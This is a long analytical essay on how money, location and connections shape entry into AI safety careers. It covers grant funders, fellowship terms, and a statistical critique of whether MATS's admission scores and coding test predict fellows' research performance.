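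Without the grants, none of those 45 could have gone full-time, so the filter has weakened. But more than half the money went to people who could have entered the field without it, although it may have helped them enter sooner. A funder that gave strict preference to people without other money could have given all 100 grants to them. However, savings are easy to hide, and a strict test would favour someone who had spent their whole salary over someone who had saved part of the same salary.

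Small grants could remove the rest of the filter by paying for the earlier work. BlueDot's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* describes an earlier stage of that program, when applicants needed concrete work in progress and a specific cost that was holding it up. BlueDot now invites people to apply for time to explore or begin something new, so a beginner could in principle use a rapid grant to produce the evidence and then apply for a career transition grant. The average rapid grant would pay for roughly three weeks, though, which is about enough for the 150-hour project if the person can take unpaid leave.

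It is not known how many people have moved from a rapid grant to a career transition grant. There are 16 rapid grants for every career transition grant, so even if all 84 career transition grants had followed a rapid grant, only 6% of rapid grants would have been followed by one. Many of the other rapid grants were probably never meant to lead to a career change, since they paid for things like venues and computing.

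BlueDot is also more likely to give rapid grants to people who have taken its courses or who are active in the AI safety community. The courses are free, but an outsider needs to have heard of BlueDot and have time to take one. A former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, commenting on Bergal's account, had become sceptical of an arrangement that "moved money primarily within existing social circles". Open application forms help with this only if reviewers don't rely too heavily on whether they know the applicant's referees.

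The old fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, said in a late 2024 fundraising appeal that it had been making fewer grants to people starting out and more to people who were successful in mid-career or already had some training. Its main example was MATS, where usually more than two thirds of each cohort applied to the fund. A grant that becomes available after a fellowship comes too late for someone who can't afford the months before it, even if the fund could reasonably say that courses and fellowships now supported beginners.

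Who can accept a grant also depends on the size of the stipend. Oliver Habryka, then one of the fund's managers, said in the report by Bergal and colleagues that the rule of thumb was industry pay minus 30%, and that self-employed people should get 20–40% more than employees to cover insurance, taxes and administration. When money ran short, Habryka considered much lower stipends but expected them to lose a lot of talent. Halving the stipend lets a fund support twice as many people, but only those who can live on half as much. They would tend to be young, without dependants, or able to supplement the grant from savings.

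### Countries that funders cannot pay

BlueDot can't send money to 23 countries and territories, and the list is the same for every program. Several, such as North Korea and Iran, are under heavy international sanctions. The list also includes India and China, which together have more than a third of the world's population and many of its programmers. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* accepts applications from anywhere, but warns that sending money to India or Russia is close to impossible, so a grant to someone living there is unlikely.

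This filter selects people by where they live, regardless of ability. An Indian engineer in London can receive the money, but an equally good one in Bangalore would have to emigrate first. That excludes anyone there who can't afford to move, even though small grants are supposed to help people who lack the savings for a first step.

Coefficient Giving takes applications from any country and publishes no such list, so it is the most promising of these funders for someone in India. But it is slower than BlueDot and has no equivalent of the five-day rapid grant.

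### How waiting uses up savings

An applicant who has already left a job lives on savings while the funder decides. The table shows what the wait costs someone who starts with six months of savings and spends $5,000 a month.

| Funder | Wait for a decision | Spent while waiting | Share of six months' savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, rapid grant | 5 days | $800 | 3% |
| BlueDot, career transition grant | 2 weeks | $2,300 | 8% |
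| Long-Term Future Fund, median 2022–23 | 29 days | $4,800 | 16% |
| Coefficient Giving, target | 6 weeks | $6,900 | 23% |
| Long-Term Future Fund, mean | 54 days | $8,900 | 30% |
| Lightcone Commons, application on the deadline | 2 months | $10,000 | 33% |
| Lightcone Commons, application just after it | 5 months | $25,000 | 83% |

The last two rows follow from Habryka's timetable. Applications for the first round closed on 22 August 2026, and recommendations were due by 22 October. Anyone who applied later would hear three months after the October date. Donors then have up to two months to pay, so in the worst case the money arrives seven months after the application, after the savings have run out. Lightcone Commons also has a quicker route, in which donors can give chosen people a budget to make grants on the spot, but an applicant has to get the attention of one of those people.

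Someone who still has a job keeps earning during the same delay. It therefore makes sense to apply before resigning, and most people with jobs can do that. People who have lost a job, or whose degree or fellowship has just ended, don't have that option. They have to cover their own expenses while the funder decides, and if the answer is no, they have less time left to try anything else.

Unpredictable waits make this worse. Someone with two months of savings could plan around a decision that always took 54 days, but not around one that usually takes a month and occasionally takes four. EA Funds acknowledges that applicants who can't get money in time may choose a PhD or a secure job instead. These applicants withdraw or never reply to the offer, so they don't count as rejections in the acceptance rate.

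The grants also run out. Coefficient's career grants are one-off by default, and most last less than a year. A person who hasn't found a paid position when the grant ends is back to living on savings, with a gap on their CV that an ordinary employer may not understand.

### How much money this is

Rough public figures for the main funders of AI safety add up to about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of each total. The totals include some double counting because funders also give to each other.

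Grants to individuals are a tiny share of these totals. The Long-Term Future Fund gave away about $3 million in 2025, roughly 0.5% of that year's total. BlueDot's rapid and career transition grants together come to $9.6 million, about 0.5% of the expected total for 2026, and some of that money went to biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's *Support for career development and transitions* lists $6.7 million in grants to individuals from 2022 to 2024, or a little over $2 million a year.

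Governments and large donors find it easier to pay institutions than individuals. UK AISI, the British institute where Souly works, has put together £27 million with its partners for alignment research, about as much as the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in nine years. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and has announced its first 60 grantees. The money can pay a newcomer's salary, but usually only after a university or company has decided to hire them.

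The Long-Term Future Fund estimated that $1 million buys about ten person-years of work. At that rate, one percent of this year's expected total, or $18 million, would pay for 180 person-years, enough to fund 360 people for six months each. That is a lot of people for a field this size, so lack of money doesn't look like the main reason individual grants are scarce, at least in 2026. The work of assessing small applications, the legal difficulty of paying individuals, and doubts about whether the field needs more junior people seem more important.

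Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the wealth behind several of the biggest funders depends heavily on the value of AI companies. If those valuations fell sharply, funders would presumably raise their bar for grants, as the Long-Term Future Fund did in 2022. People halfway through a career change who were counting on a second grant would be the most exposed.

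### What became of the applicants

No published study follows the people these funders turned down. The evidence on the people they paid consists of individual stories and a few impressions. The Long-Term Future Fund suggested that readers think of junior people they respect in the field and search for their names together with the fund's. This search will find real successes, but it misses grantees who left the field and can't show which successful grantees would have succeeded without the money.

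Even successful grants can be hard to judge. The fund paid the independent researcher Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, and Smith's team published a method for finding interpretable features inside language models. Zhang and colleagues rate this line of work, which Anthropic was also pursuing, among the most meaningful advances of 2023. A senior researcher who saw a draft of their report strongly objected that Anthropic's version was much more valuable because it gave other researchers enough evidence to build on.

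Training programs have not published much better evidence of their effects. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) checked 17 of them, including BlueDot, and found none that had published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants. Coefficient Giving reviewed proposals from career programs and also noticed that they track their results unevenly. BlueDot requires a report at the end of each career transition grant and may ask for another later, so it should accumulate information about its grantees, but not about the applicants it rejected. For now, nobody can judge career grants by what happened to the people who applied for them.

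The Long-Term Future Fund's records might allow a fairly good comparison between people who got grants and similar applicants who didn't. The fund raised its bar because it was short of money, so ratings that earned a grant in early 2022 led to a refusal in 2023. By the fund's own figures, 28% of the earlier grants had ratings between the old and new bars, which is probably several dozen people. Someone could compare where they are now with where similarly rated applicants from 2023 are. The job market changed between the two years, so any difference might not be due to the grants alone.

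It would be much more informative if the applicants also said what savings they had at the time. If refused applicants with savings entered the field as often as the grantees, while those without savings mostly didn't, the grants would have made a difference almost entirely for people without savings. A funder with a limited budget should then ask applicants about their savings.

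## Paid fellowships: what MATS offers, where it meets and whom it admits

A fellowship provides a mentor as well as money, unlike a career grant. MATS, a fellowship covering alignment, security and governance, has more than 600 alumni and moved to three cohorts a year in 2026.

### What a fellow receives

For summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow $15,000 for 12 weeks and $12,000 for computing, and covered housing, meals and travel. The autumn cohort lasted ten weeks. For winter 2027, MATS is offering $6,400 a month, or $19,200 in all, and is again covering housing, meals and travel.

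Möhn had to pay for everything out of $5,000 a month. A winter fellow gets more than that and doesn't pay for housing or food in Berkeley. A fellow who spends $1,500 a month on everything else would finish the 12 weeks with about $14,700 before tax, enough for nearly three more months at Möhn's rate. Fellows without other commitments can therefore add to their savings instead of drawing on them. Those still paying rent or a mortgage at home will save much less.

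About three quarters of fellows go on to a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which pays $7,680 a month for the winter cohort. More than 80% of those who apply for the extension get it. MATS decides based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the work done in the first 12 weeks. Most people who get into MATS can therefore expect 9 to 15 months of paid research, longer than most of Coefficient Giving's career grants.

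### Where fellows work

Most fellows work in Berkeley. Those who choose London usually do so to be near their mentor or because they prefer the UK. MATS decides on remote participation case by case, based mainly on what the mentor wants, and many mentors are open to it for people with family obligations. The winter announcement, however, mentions remote work only for "exceptional candidates". Fellows can do the extension from Berkeley, London or elsewhere.

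MATS provides J-1 (exchange visitor) visas to foreigners who come to the US, but offers no visa support for London. People who have trouble getting a US visa can probably work from the London office, but only if they can already enter and work in Britain.

About half of all fellows are international. The figure doesn't show how many moved countries to attend, since a foreign student already at an American university would presumably count as international.

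### Other fellowships

Anthropic's fellowship pays far more. It offered $3,850 a week for four months to the cohorts that started in May and July 2026. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 35% of past fellows later joined the company, according to Anthropic's alignment blog. The table also gives the terms of Constellation's Astra Fellowship, from *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, and of GovAI's governance research fellowship, from *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*.

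| Fellowship | Length | Pay | Place | Visa help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | Berkeley or London, occasionally remote | J-1 for the US, none for London |
| Anthropic, mid-2026 | 4 months | About $16,700 a month | Berkeley or London, or remote within the US, UK or Canada | None |
| Astra, 2026–27 | 5 months | $8,400 a month | Berkeley, or London for people based in the UK; rarely remote | J-1, and some student visas |
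| GovAI, winter 2027 | 3 months | £4,000 a month, plus travel support and weekday lunches | London | 3-month UK work visas |

Anthropic's fellowship pays the most and is the hardest for foreigners to join. Fellows need permission to work in the US, the UK or Canada, and have to live there during the fellowship. An engineer in Bangalore, whom BlueDot can't pay, would be ineligible for Anthropic's fellowship too, but could go to MATS or Astra on a J-1 visa. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship whose fellows can work in Berkeley or remotely, but did not give the stipend.

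### From 2,203 applications to 108 fellows

MATS publishes only a range for its acceptance rate, 4–7%. The exact counts for summer 2026 come from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned set of 31 short analyses of application data, dated 10 May 2026 and written to help design the autumn admissions. The table combines the stage counts in MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* with the acceptance count in its *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*.

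| Stage | People | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 40% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 65% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor group | 189 | 36% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 67% |
| Accepted | 108 | 86% |

On the main count, 5.7% of applicants got an offer. The counts aren't perfectly consistent, though. For example, the analysis of matching puts 1,059 people at the mentor stage instead of 804.

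In earlier cohorts, each mentor group reviewed its own applicants. In summer 2026, MATS first reviewed everyone centrally. It used a language model to remove people who clearly fell below a minimum standard, then to grade the rest against written criteria. For experimental research, by far the most popular area, research skills made up half of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills such as communication 15%. Most of the cuts, about 1,200 people, were based on this central score.

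The grading also depended on how closely an applicant's experience matched the research they wanted to do. Applicants with direct experience kept their full research score, while those from an adjacent field had it multiplied by 0.85 and those from a distant field by 0.6. If two applicants both scored 3 for everything, the one with direct experience would end up with 3.0 and the one from a distant field with 2.4. The average among experimental applicants who reached the mentors was just under 2.5, so the reduction can move someone from well above that average to slightly below it.

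Research in a closely related field is probably better evidence than research in a distant one. But a physicist who doesn't want their research to count for less has to do some alignment research first, usually without pay.

After the central review, applicants chose which mentor groups to apply to, and each group ranked the people it wanted. The mentors therefore had the final say, and they ranked fewer than a quarter of the people who reached them. The 63 people who were ranked but got no offer went on a waiting list. Of the 108 who accepted places, 40 joined their first-choice group and 66 joined one of their top three.

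None of this shows directly whether money or location affected who got in. MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* tracks gender and race, but not income or country. In summer 2026, 8.3% of men and 7.0% of women met the mentors' standard, a difference that could be due to chance. Evidence about access therefore has to be indirect, and two signs stand out in the data.

### Referees from inside the field

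Each applicant could name two referees. Mentor groups ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, and 7.2% of everyone else, a gap of 12.4 percentage points. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* gives the next largest gap as about 4 points, for referees who were academics in AI and machine learning.

Part of the larger gap comes from including 412 people with no recorded referee in the 7.2% figure. Many of them had dropped out before referees were recorded, and mentors ranked only three of the 412. Excluding them raises the rate for everyone else to 8.9% and narrows the gap to 10.7 points.

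The pattern persists among experimental applicants who reached the mentors. The published figures imply that the share with a referee from an AI safety organisation was about 14 percentage points higher among ranked applicants in this group than among unranked ones, compared with 16 points in the whole pool. The analysis treats having such a referee as a weak predictor, which is true in the sense that it can't identify most of the people mentors will want, because three quarters of the applicants they ranked had no such referee.

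The innocent explanation is that people who have worked with an AI safety organisation have relevant experience, and that their referees know what good alignment research looks like. According to *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, a forum discussion, employers care so much about this because senior researchers can supervise only a few people each, so they want newcomers who need little help. It argues that the best evidence of that is a reference from someone whose judgement they trust.

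The troubling explanation is that these references are easier to get for people who could afford to volunteer on a project, or who live near the organisations and meet their staff. Suppose two people are equally good at research, but only one spent a summer in Berkeley. If mentors prefer that person because they recognise the referee's name, the advantage comes from money and location but looks like ability. Other programs may also favour referees they know. Constellation, for example, encourages Astra applicants to include a referee from its own network where possible.

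The data can't separate the two explanations, because nobody has compared applicants of equal ability with and without such a referee. In the previous cohort, mentors rated fellows with such a referee slightly higher than the others, at 7.65 out of 10 against 7.31, according to MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* If mentors had been admitting weak applicants because they recognised the referee's name, those fellows should have done worse than the others. But only 32 fellows had such a referee, and the same connections may have influenced the mentors' ratings.

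Even if connections explained the whole 12.4-point gap, they would account for about 31 of the 189 people whom mentors ranked. This estimate excludes anyone who never applied because they had nobody to name.

### Applicants who try again

About a quarter of summer applicants had applied to MATS before. Mentor groups ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants.

MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* attributes most of this difference to the earlier stages, because the gap narrows among experimental applicants who reached the mentors. The ratio does fall, from about 2.4 to 1.8, but the gap in percentage points grows from 9 to 11. Mentors ranked 25.9% of these returning applicants and 14.6% of the first-timers, although the two groups had almost the same average score from the central review (2.51 and 2.44). So mentors preferred returning applicants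 for reasons not reflected in the central score.

Those reasons could be good ones. People who nearly got in are more likely to apply again than people who were far off, and many will have spent the time between attempts learning or finishing a project. Their research proposals may have been better. But they may also have learned what scores well on the forms and in interviews, or met some of the mentors in the meantime.

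More worryingly, only people with savings may be able to keep improving and reapplying. Repeated attempts make a large difference. If two thirds of ranked applicants get an offer, as they did overall, a first-time applicant has about a 4% chance and a returning applicant about 10%. Someone who applies three times would then have a 22% chance of at least one offer. That is probably too high, because people who reapply are likely to be stronger than those who give up. But even if the chance were 4% each time, about 12% of people who applied three times would get an offer.

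Reapplying doesn't have to use up savings, though. The general application takes only a few hours, so somebody with a job can apply to all three cohorts in a year. MATS encourages people to try again and doesn't hold earlier attempts against them. But applicants may need savings to do enough between attempts to become stronger candidates.

MATS records whether people have applied before, but not to which cohort. The analysis recommends recording the cohort and how far they got, which would help separate real improvement from self-selection. Asking applicants about their savings would also help with this.

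### What the pay does not cover

The MATS stipend doesn't pay for time spent preparing to apply. MATS doesn't require experience in AI safety, but it advises applicants to join research programs such as SPAR, publish their findings and build relationships with referees.

It is less clear how much of this preparation is necessary. Applicants told MATS which kinds of AI safety activity they had taken part in, such as courses and research programs. According to MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, the number of kinds hardly predicted whom mentors would rank. The number of years an applicant had been involved predicted it somewhat better, but still weakly. Collecting programs for the sake of it doesn't seem to help much, although a count doesn't distinguish a serious research project from a weekend course.

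A question that asked applicants to order AI risks by importance was a better predictor. Mentors ranked 15.1% of the fifth of applicants whose answers agreed most with a reference ordering, and 3.8% of the fifth whose answers agreed least. Anyone can learn the field's priorities from free reading, but people who already talk to its researchers can learn them more easily.

*My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes getting into the autumn 2026 cohort with no AI safety or machine learning background on the author's CV. The author had recently finished a degree in mathematics and computer science, had written three research papers, and was working as a software intern. This case shows that not every applicant needs months of unpaid alignment research. But universities had already given the author the chance to do research, which a self-taught programmer might have had to arrange alone.

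The application took 35 to 40 hours. Most of that time went on the second stage, which lasted about a week and required two tests and written answers for nine mentor groups. Eight of the groups said no. The author thinks 4 hours of tests and 12 of writing would have been enough. Even those 16 hours are twice what someone with eight free hours a week could spend during that stage. GovAI pays applicants for its work test, which makes it easier to take a day or two off work.

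General applications for the winter 2027 program closed on 6 September, more than four months before it begins on 19 January. A person with no income who spends $5,000 a month would use about $22,000 between those dates, more than the entire stipend. Someone with a job can keep earning during the wait, but few employers will hold a post open for 10 to 12 weeks while an employee tries another career. Most people would have to resign before they knew whether they would get the extension. In the application account, the applicant had only a few days to accept and gave up a place on a master's course at Carnegie Mellon.

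Resigning is less risky for people who are already established. In November 2026, Anthropic was taking applications for a residency for professors, founders and senior engineers that paid at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. A MATS fellow gets $6,400 a month, equivalent to $76,800 a year, plus housing and meals. MATS has also started a residency of 6 to 24 months. Part of it offers experienced researchers from other fields "a dedicated runway" to move into AI safety. MATS says this part isn't for people who are new to research, so beginners first have to win a place on the 12-week fellowship.

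People who care for children or an elderly parent, or whose partner can't leave a job, may be unable to move to Berkeley even with free housing. MATS can let people arrive late or leave early. It can also reduce the commitment from 40 hours a week to 20, but only for "exceptionally strong candidates" with other serious responsibilities. A parent who needs part-time hours must therefore be a stronger applicant than somebody who can move to Berkeley and work full-time. If the parent also needs a J-1 visa, they can't work part-time in Berkeley and would have to take part remotely or from the UK.

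## Whether MATS's admission scores predict research performance

If MATS admits the applicants who would do the best research, its scores should predict how well fellows do in the program. MATS seems to have published more evidence on this than any other program in the field, in the same unsigned set of analyses that gives the counts for summer 2026. In several of these analyses, the text contradicts the tables. The data notes mention "project memory", which suggests that an AI system did some of the drafting. The tables are more reliable than the text where the two disagree.

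### AUC, correlation and range restriction

AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a score separates two groups. Here, it is the chance that a randomly chosen admitted applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For several features together, such as test scores and education, the usual measure is the share of variance explained, which is how much of the spread in an outcome the features account for. With one feature, this share is the square of the correlation. A test that correlated with research performance at 0.5 would explain only 25% of the variance, but it would still be well worth using.

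MATS can observe the performance only of people it admitted, so range restriction affects everything it knows about performance. Ten invented applicants show how misleading this can be:

| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Performance, if admitted | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 7 |

Across all ten, the correlation between score and performance is 0.88. A program that admits the top four sees only the last four columns, where the correlation is −0.4. It would conclude the score was useless, even though it had used the score to admit the right four people.

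That example is contrived, but the effect is also large in ordinary cases. If scores and performance follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.5 among all applicants falls to about 0.23 among the top-scoring tenth. In a sample of 60 fellows, the observed correlation could then fall anywhere from about zero to 0.46 by chance.

### Predicting whom mentors choose

When MATS did these analyses, the summer 2026 program had only just begun and mentors had not yet rated its fellows. The main outcome available for that cohort was therefore whether at least one mentor group had ranked an applicant. This can show whether the central score (the composite) agrees with mentors' judgments, but not whether either accurately reflects research ability.

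MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that the composite score predicted which applicants mentors ranked, with an AUC of 0.82 among the 1,683 people who applied for experimental research and 0.68 among the 791 who reached the mentors. The higher figure is inflated because the score largely determined who reached the mentors, so most low scorers could not be ranked, whatever a mentor would have thought of them.

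Mentors ranked 29% of the top fifth of this pool, 8% of the next fifth and at most 3% of each remaining fifth. The text gives a figure of 60–70% for the top tenth, which is impossible if the figure for the whole top fifth is 29%.

MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* divides 575 of the finalists, the people who reached the mentors, into tenths by composite score:

| Tenth (lowest first) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
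|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share ranked by mentors | 19% | 7% | 30% | 2% | 28% | 16% | 26% | 28% | 35% | 38% |

Ability, Money and Place says that mentors rank almost nobody below a certain composite score. It suggests rejecting finalists below the 30th or 40th percentile, which it says should lose no one with a real chance. But according to its table, a cut at the 30th percentile would have removed about 32 of the 130 finalists in the sample whom mentors ranked. Some of those 32 probably reached the mentors by a route that bypassed the composite, which makes it even odder to use the composite to remove them. Finalists in the top tenth were only moderately more likely to be ranked than those in the middle.

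The composite is even worse at predicting how mentors ranked the people they wanted. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the two rankings for 25 mentor groups and finds correlations from −0.60 to 0.88, with a median of 0.20. But most groups ranked ten people or fewer. With five people, chance alone often produces a correlation of 0.5 or more in either direction, so the spread is weak evidence that mentors disagree with the score. There is some evidence that mentors want different skills, which would make any single score a compromise. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that groups studying the inside of models put more weight on mathematics, while groups working on controlling AI systems put more on software engineering and communication.

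MATS chose the weights in the composite by judgement. Its *Are the composite weights right?* refits them to mentors' rankings of 480 finalists. The refit gives no weight to skill in machine learning engineering, which makes up 17.5% of the composite, and about triples the weight of mathematics. The refitted reductions for research in an adjacent or distant field are almost the same as the ones MATS chose. This shows that mentors share MATS's preference for direct experience, but not that a physicist whose score MATS reduced would have done worse research.

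A test in which 393 finalists evaluated a hypothetical research direction predicted mentors' choices about as well as the composite did. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.63 for the test and 0.62 for the composite in the same group, yet the correlation between the two scores is only 0.03. The scores must measure different things, both of which mentors like or at least associate with what they like. The test was easy to game, since 24 people whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools scored as high on average as those in the best category, though mentors ranked only three of the 24.

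Using more measures together doesn't improve the prediction much. MATS's *Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* counts how many of five measures each finalist was above the median on. Mentors ranked 9% of the finalists who were above the median on none of the measures and 67% (16 of 24) of those who were above it on all five, but the AUC of this count is still only 0.68. The same analysis recommends showing mentors the count alongside the composite score, which implies that mentors could already see the composite score. If so, some of the agreement between the score and mentors' rankings may come from mentors following the score.

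### The coding test

For several cohorts, MATS gave applicants a timed coding test from the company CodeSignal. After the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS planned to screen more applicants for software engineering ability, and the test was an obvious way to do it. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the scores with admission decisions and with mentors' ratings of fellows during the program. Cohorts seven to nine were the three before the summer 2026 cohort.

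| Cohort | Applicants | AUC for admission | Fellows with ratings | Correlation with mentors' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 499 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| Eighth | 894 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| Ninth | 924 | 0.78 | 71 | 0.02 |

The coding test helped determine who got in, but admitted fellows who scored higher on it did no better at research. The correlation between score and research performance averages about −0.09 across the three cohorts. With 198 fellows, the true correlation for people like them is unlikely to be above about 0.06. Combining the cohorts makes this estimate much more certain than one from any single cohort.

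Simple range restriction can't explain much of this. Mentors looked at many other things, so fellows' coding scores were probably almost as spread out as applicants'. It matters more that mentors accept a weak coder only when something else about the applicant is impressive. The weak coders who become fellows therefore tend to be unusually strong in other ways, which hides any benefit of being good at coding.

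The ratings show signs of this. Mentors scored fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the program's mission. Coding scores correlated with mission alignment at −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14 in the three cohorts. All three correlations are negative, though MATS describes such figures as small and inconsistent. This could happen if MATS let in weak coders only when they were very committed, even if good coders in general are no less committed than others.

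If we assume that mentors' overall judgement of an applicant correlates with later ratings at 0.5, the figures in the table would correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.1 between coding score and performance among all applicants. So the test may slightly predict performance across the whole pool, but far too weakly to justify its influence on admission. Part of that influence may only reflect cheating, because MATS counted the scores of people caught cheating as zero.

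MATS recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight, and on this evidence that seems right. The test may also favour applicants with money. If practice raises scores on a timed test, someone with free months can improve their chance of admission without becoming a better fellow, which is what substitution means. MATS has no data on how long applicants practised.

### Predicting mentors' ratings

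MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* predicts mentors' ratings from the coding test, education and counts of applicants' skills at different levels. For the eighth and ninth cohorts, it adds reviewers' scores for research independence, publications, technical execution and motivation. According to the text, these features explain under 25% of the variance in mentors' ratings, but the table gives 8%, 34% and 26%, so the claim holds for only one of the three cohorts.

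Even so, the higher figures are too generous. A model always finds some pattern in the people it was fitted to, and with nine features and about 60 people it finds quite a lot. The standard correction for this changes the results considerably:

| Cohort | Fellows | Variance explained | Expected from meaningless features | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 57 | 8% | 9% | 0% |
| Eighth | 67 | 34% | 14% | 23% |
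| Ninth | 55 | 26% | 17% | 12% |

The application features had no detectable value for predicting research performance in the seventh cohort, but had some in the other two. The reviewers' scores may explain the difference, since the seventh cohort had no such scores. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* tests those scores alone and finds that they explain 16% of the variance in performance among 86 fellows of the eighth cohort and 18% among 59 of the ninth. Both figures fall to about 12% after correction, equivalent to a correlation of 0.35.

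A correlation of 0.35 is respectable among people who have all passed a demanding selection. It would probably be higher among all applicants, perhaps as high as 0.67 if MATS had admitted people purely on these scores. The true figure matters because the higher it is, the more exclusion lowers the average ability of those selected. In the earlier hypothetical example, shutting out 800 of the 1,000 applicants would lower that average by about 0.2 standard deviations if the correlation were 0.35, and by about 0.4 if it were 0.67.

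Human reviewers produced those scores. In summer 2026, MATS replaced them with a language model. The model's counts of applicants' skills at each level explain only 5% and 6% of the variance in the same two groups, or about 1% after correction. MATS points out that the comparison is unfair, because the model's full scores don't exist for those older applicants. For the same reason, nobody has yet checked the composite score that decided most of the summer 2026 rejections against any fellow's performance.

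References show a mismatch similar to the coding test's. Having a referee who was an AI academic helped applicants get ranked in 2026, but MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that mentors rated ninth-cohort fellows with such a referee about half a point lower than those without. The difference could easily be chance, since MATS compared several types of referee.

### What the ratings measure

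All of this assumes that mentors' ratings accurately measure fellows' research. The ratings are the best measure MATS has, but a mentor who likes a fellow may rate them higher on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single overall factor accounts for 60–69% of the variance in the four ratings. That share would be about 25% if the ratings were unrelated and 100% if they were identical.

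MATS takes this as proof of a halo, but good researchers may really be better at most of these things. Two independent ratings of the same fellow would help separate the explanations, but MATS usually has only one mentor's view. That mentor has often also chosen the fellow after reading the application. A long publication list that impressed the mentor in the spring may still influence the rating in the summer. The features would then appear to predict performance partly because the same person had judged both.

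Noise in the ratings has the opposite effect. Mentors presumably differ in how strict they are. If differences between mentors accounted for half of the variance in ratings, even perfect knowledge of each fellow's ability would explain only the other half. After interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS recommended standardised mentor evaluations, which would reduce this problem.

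MATS also has reviewers score a research plan that each fellow writes during the program. If admission scores and plan scores both reflected research ability, they should agree fairly well. In MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, they correlate at 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in the three cohorts, each with 72 to 98 fellows. The plan scores also have essentially no relation to whether fellows later published. Planning and doing research are different skills, and the newest scoring scheme also tries to judge how much a plan would reduce risks from AI. Still, anyone selecting fellows for "performance" would have to choose between predicting plan scores and predicting publication, because the same fellows would not rank highest on both.

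Ratings are also a poor guide to whether selection has improved. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives average ratings of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of 10 for the sixth to ninth cohorts and finds no clear improvement. It suggests that applicant quality sets the limit, whatever the selection process. But the ninth cohort, the first with some central review, has the highest average, and 40% of its fellows got at least 8, up from 25% in the eighth. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance, but it might come from better selection, better applicants or more lenient mentors. Mentors may also grade fellows against what they have come to expect, in which case averages would hardly change even if every cohort were stronger than the last.

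### Publications and an outside test

An advantage of using publications to measure research performance is that the mentor doesn't award them. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72, 0.76, 0.78 and 0.75 for the sixth to ninth cohorts. This looks like the strongest evidence that applications predict later work.

The AUCs are probably the weakest evidence that MATS's admission scores predict research performance. The samples have 42, 26, 21 and 87 people, and MATS measured the AUCs on the same people it had used to fit the models. For the eighth cohort, the model had about nine features to distinguish 10 people who had published from 11 who hadn't. By a rough calculation, the same numbers of meaningless features would produce AUCs of about 0.7 to 0.9 in samples like these. MATS acknowledges that the figures are optimistic, but the models may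 have no real predictive power.

The samples also seem to leave out many of the most successful fellows. MATS assigns each person to the latest cohort they took part in, and appears to count the funded extension as a separate cohort. If so, the 21 people from the eighth cohort are those who didn't stay for the extension, and the analysis omits the 75 who did. Of those 75, 63% had published, compared with 48% of the 21. Fellows from the ninth cohort had also had only about six months to publish.

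MATS says the score for an applicant's earlier publications contributed most to the prediction. People who have published before are probably more likely to publish again, but that could be because they do better research, already have collaborators, or know how to get a paper through review.

In summer 2026, a joint Anthropic and OpenAI mentor group gave some finalists a five-hour research engineering test that the group had designed itself, which provided a check on the composite independent of MATS. According to MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, the composite correlated with the test score at 0.05 among the 87 people who completed the test (95% interval −0.17 to 0.26). The coding test's correlation was slightly higher, at 0.15, but its interval also includes zero.

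Half of the composite is about research skills, so a close match with an engineering test would be surprising. But even the part meant to measure machine learning engineering correlated with the test at only 0.05. All 87 applicants had passed the central review and then impressed the joint group enough to be sent the test, so their composites were close together, which can weaken a correlation. The result is therefore consistent with the score being either useless for predicting engineering skill or moderately useful across the full applicant pool.

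The joint group turned down 80 of those people after the test, yet other mentor groups ranked 29% of the 80. One competent selector can clearly reject a person whom another in the same cohort considers a good choice.

### People who reached mentors by another route

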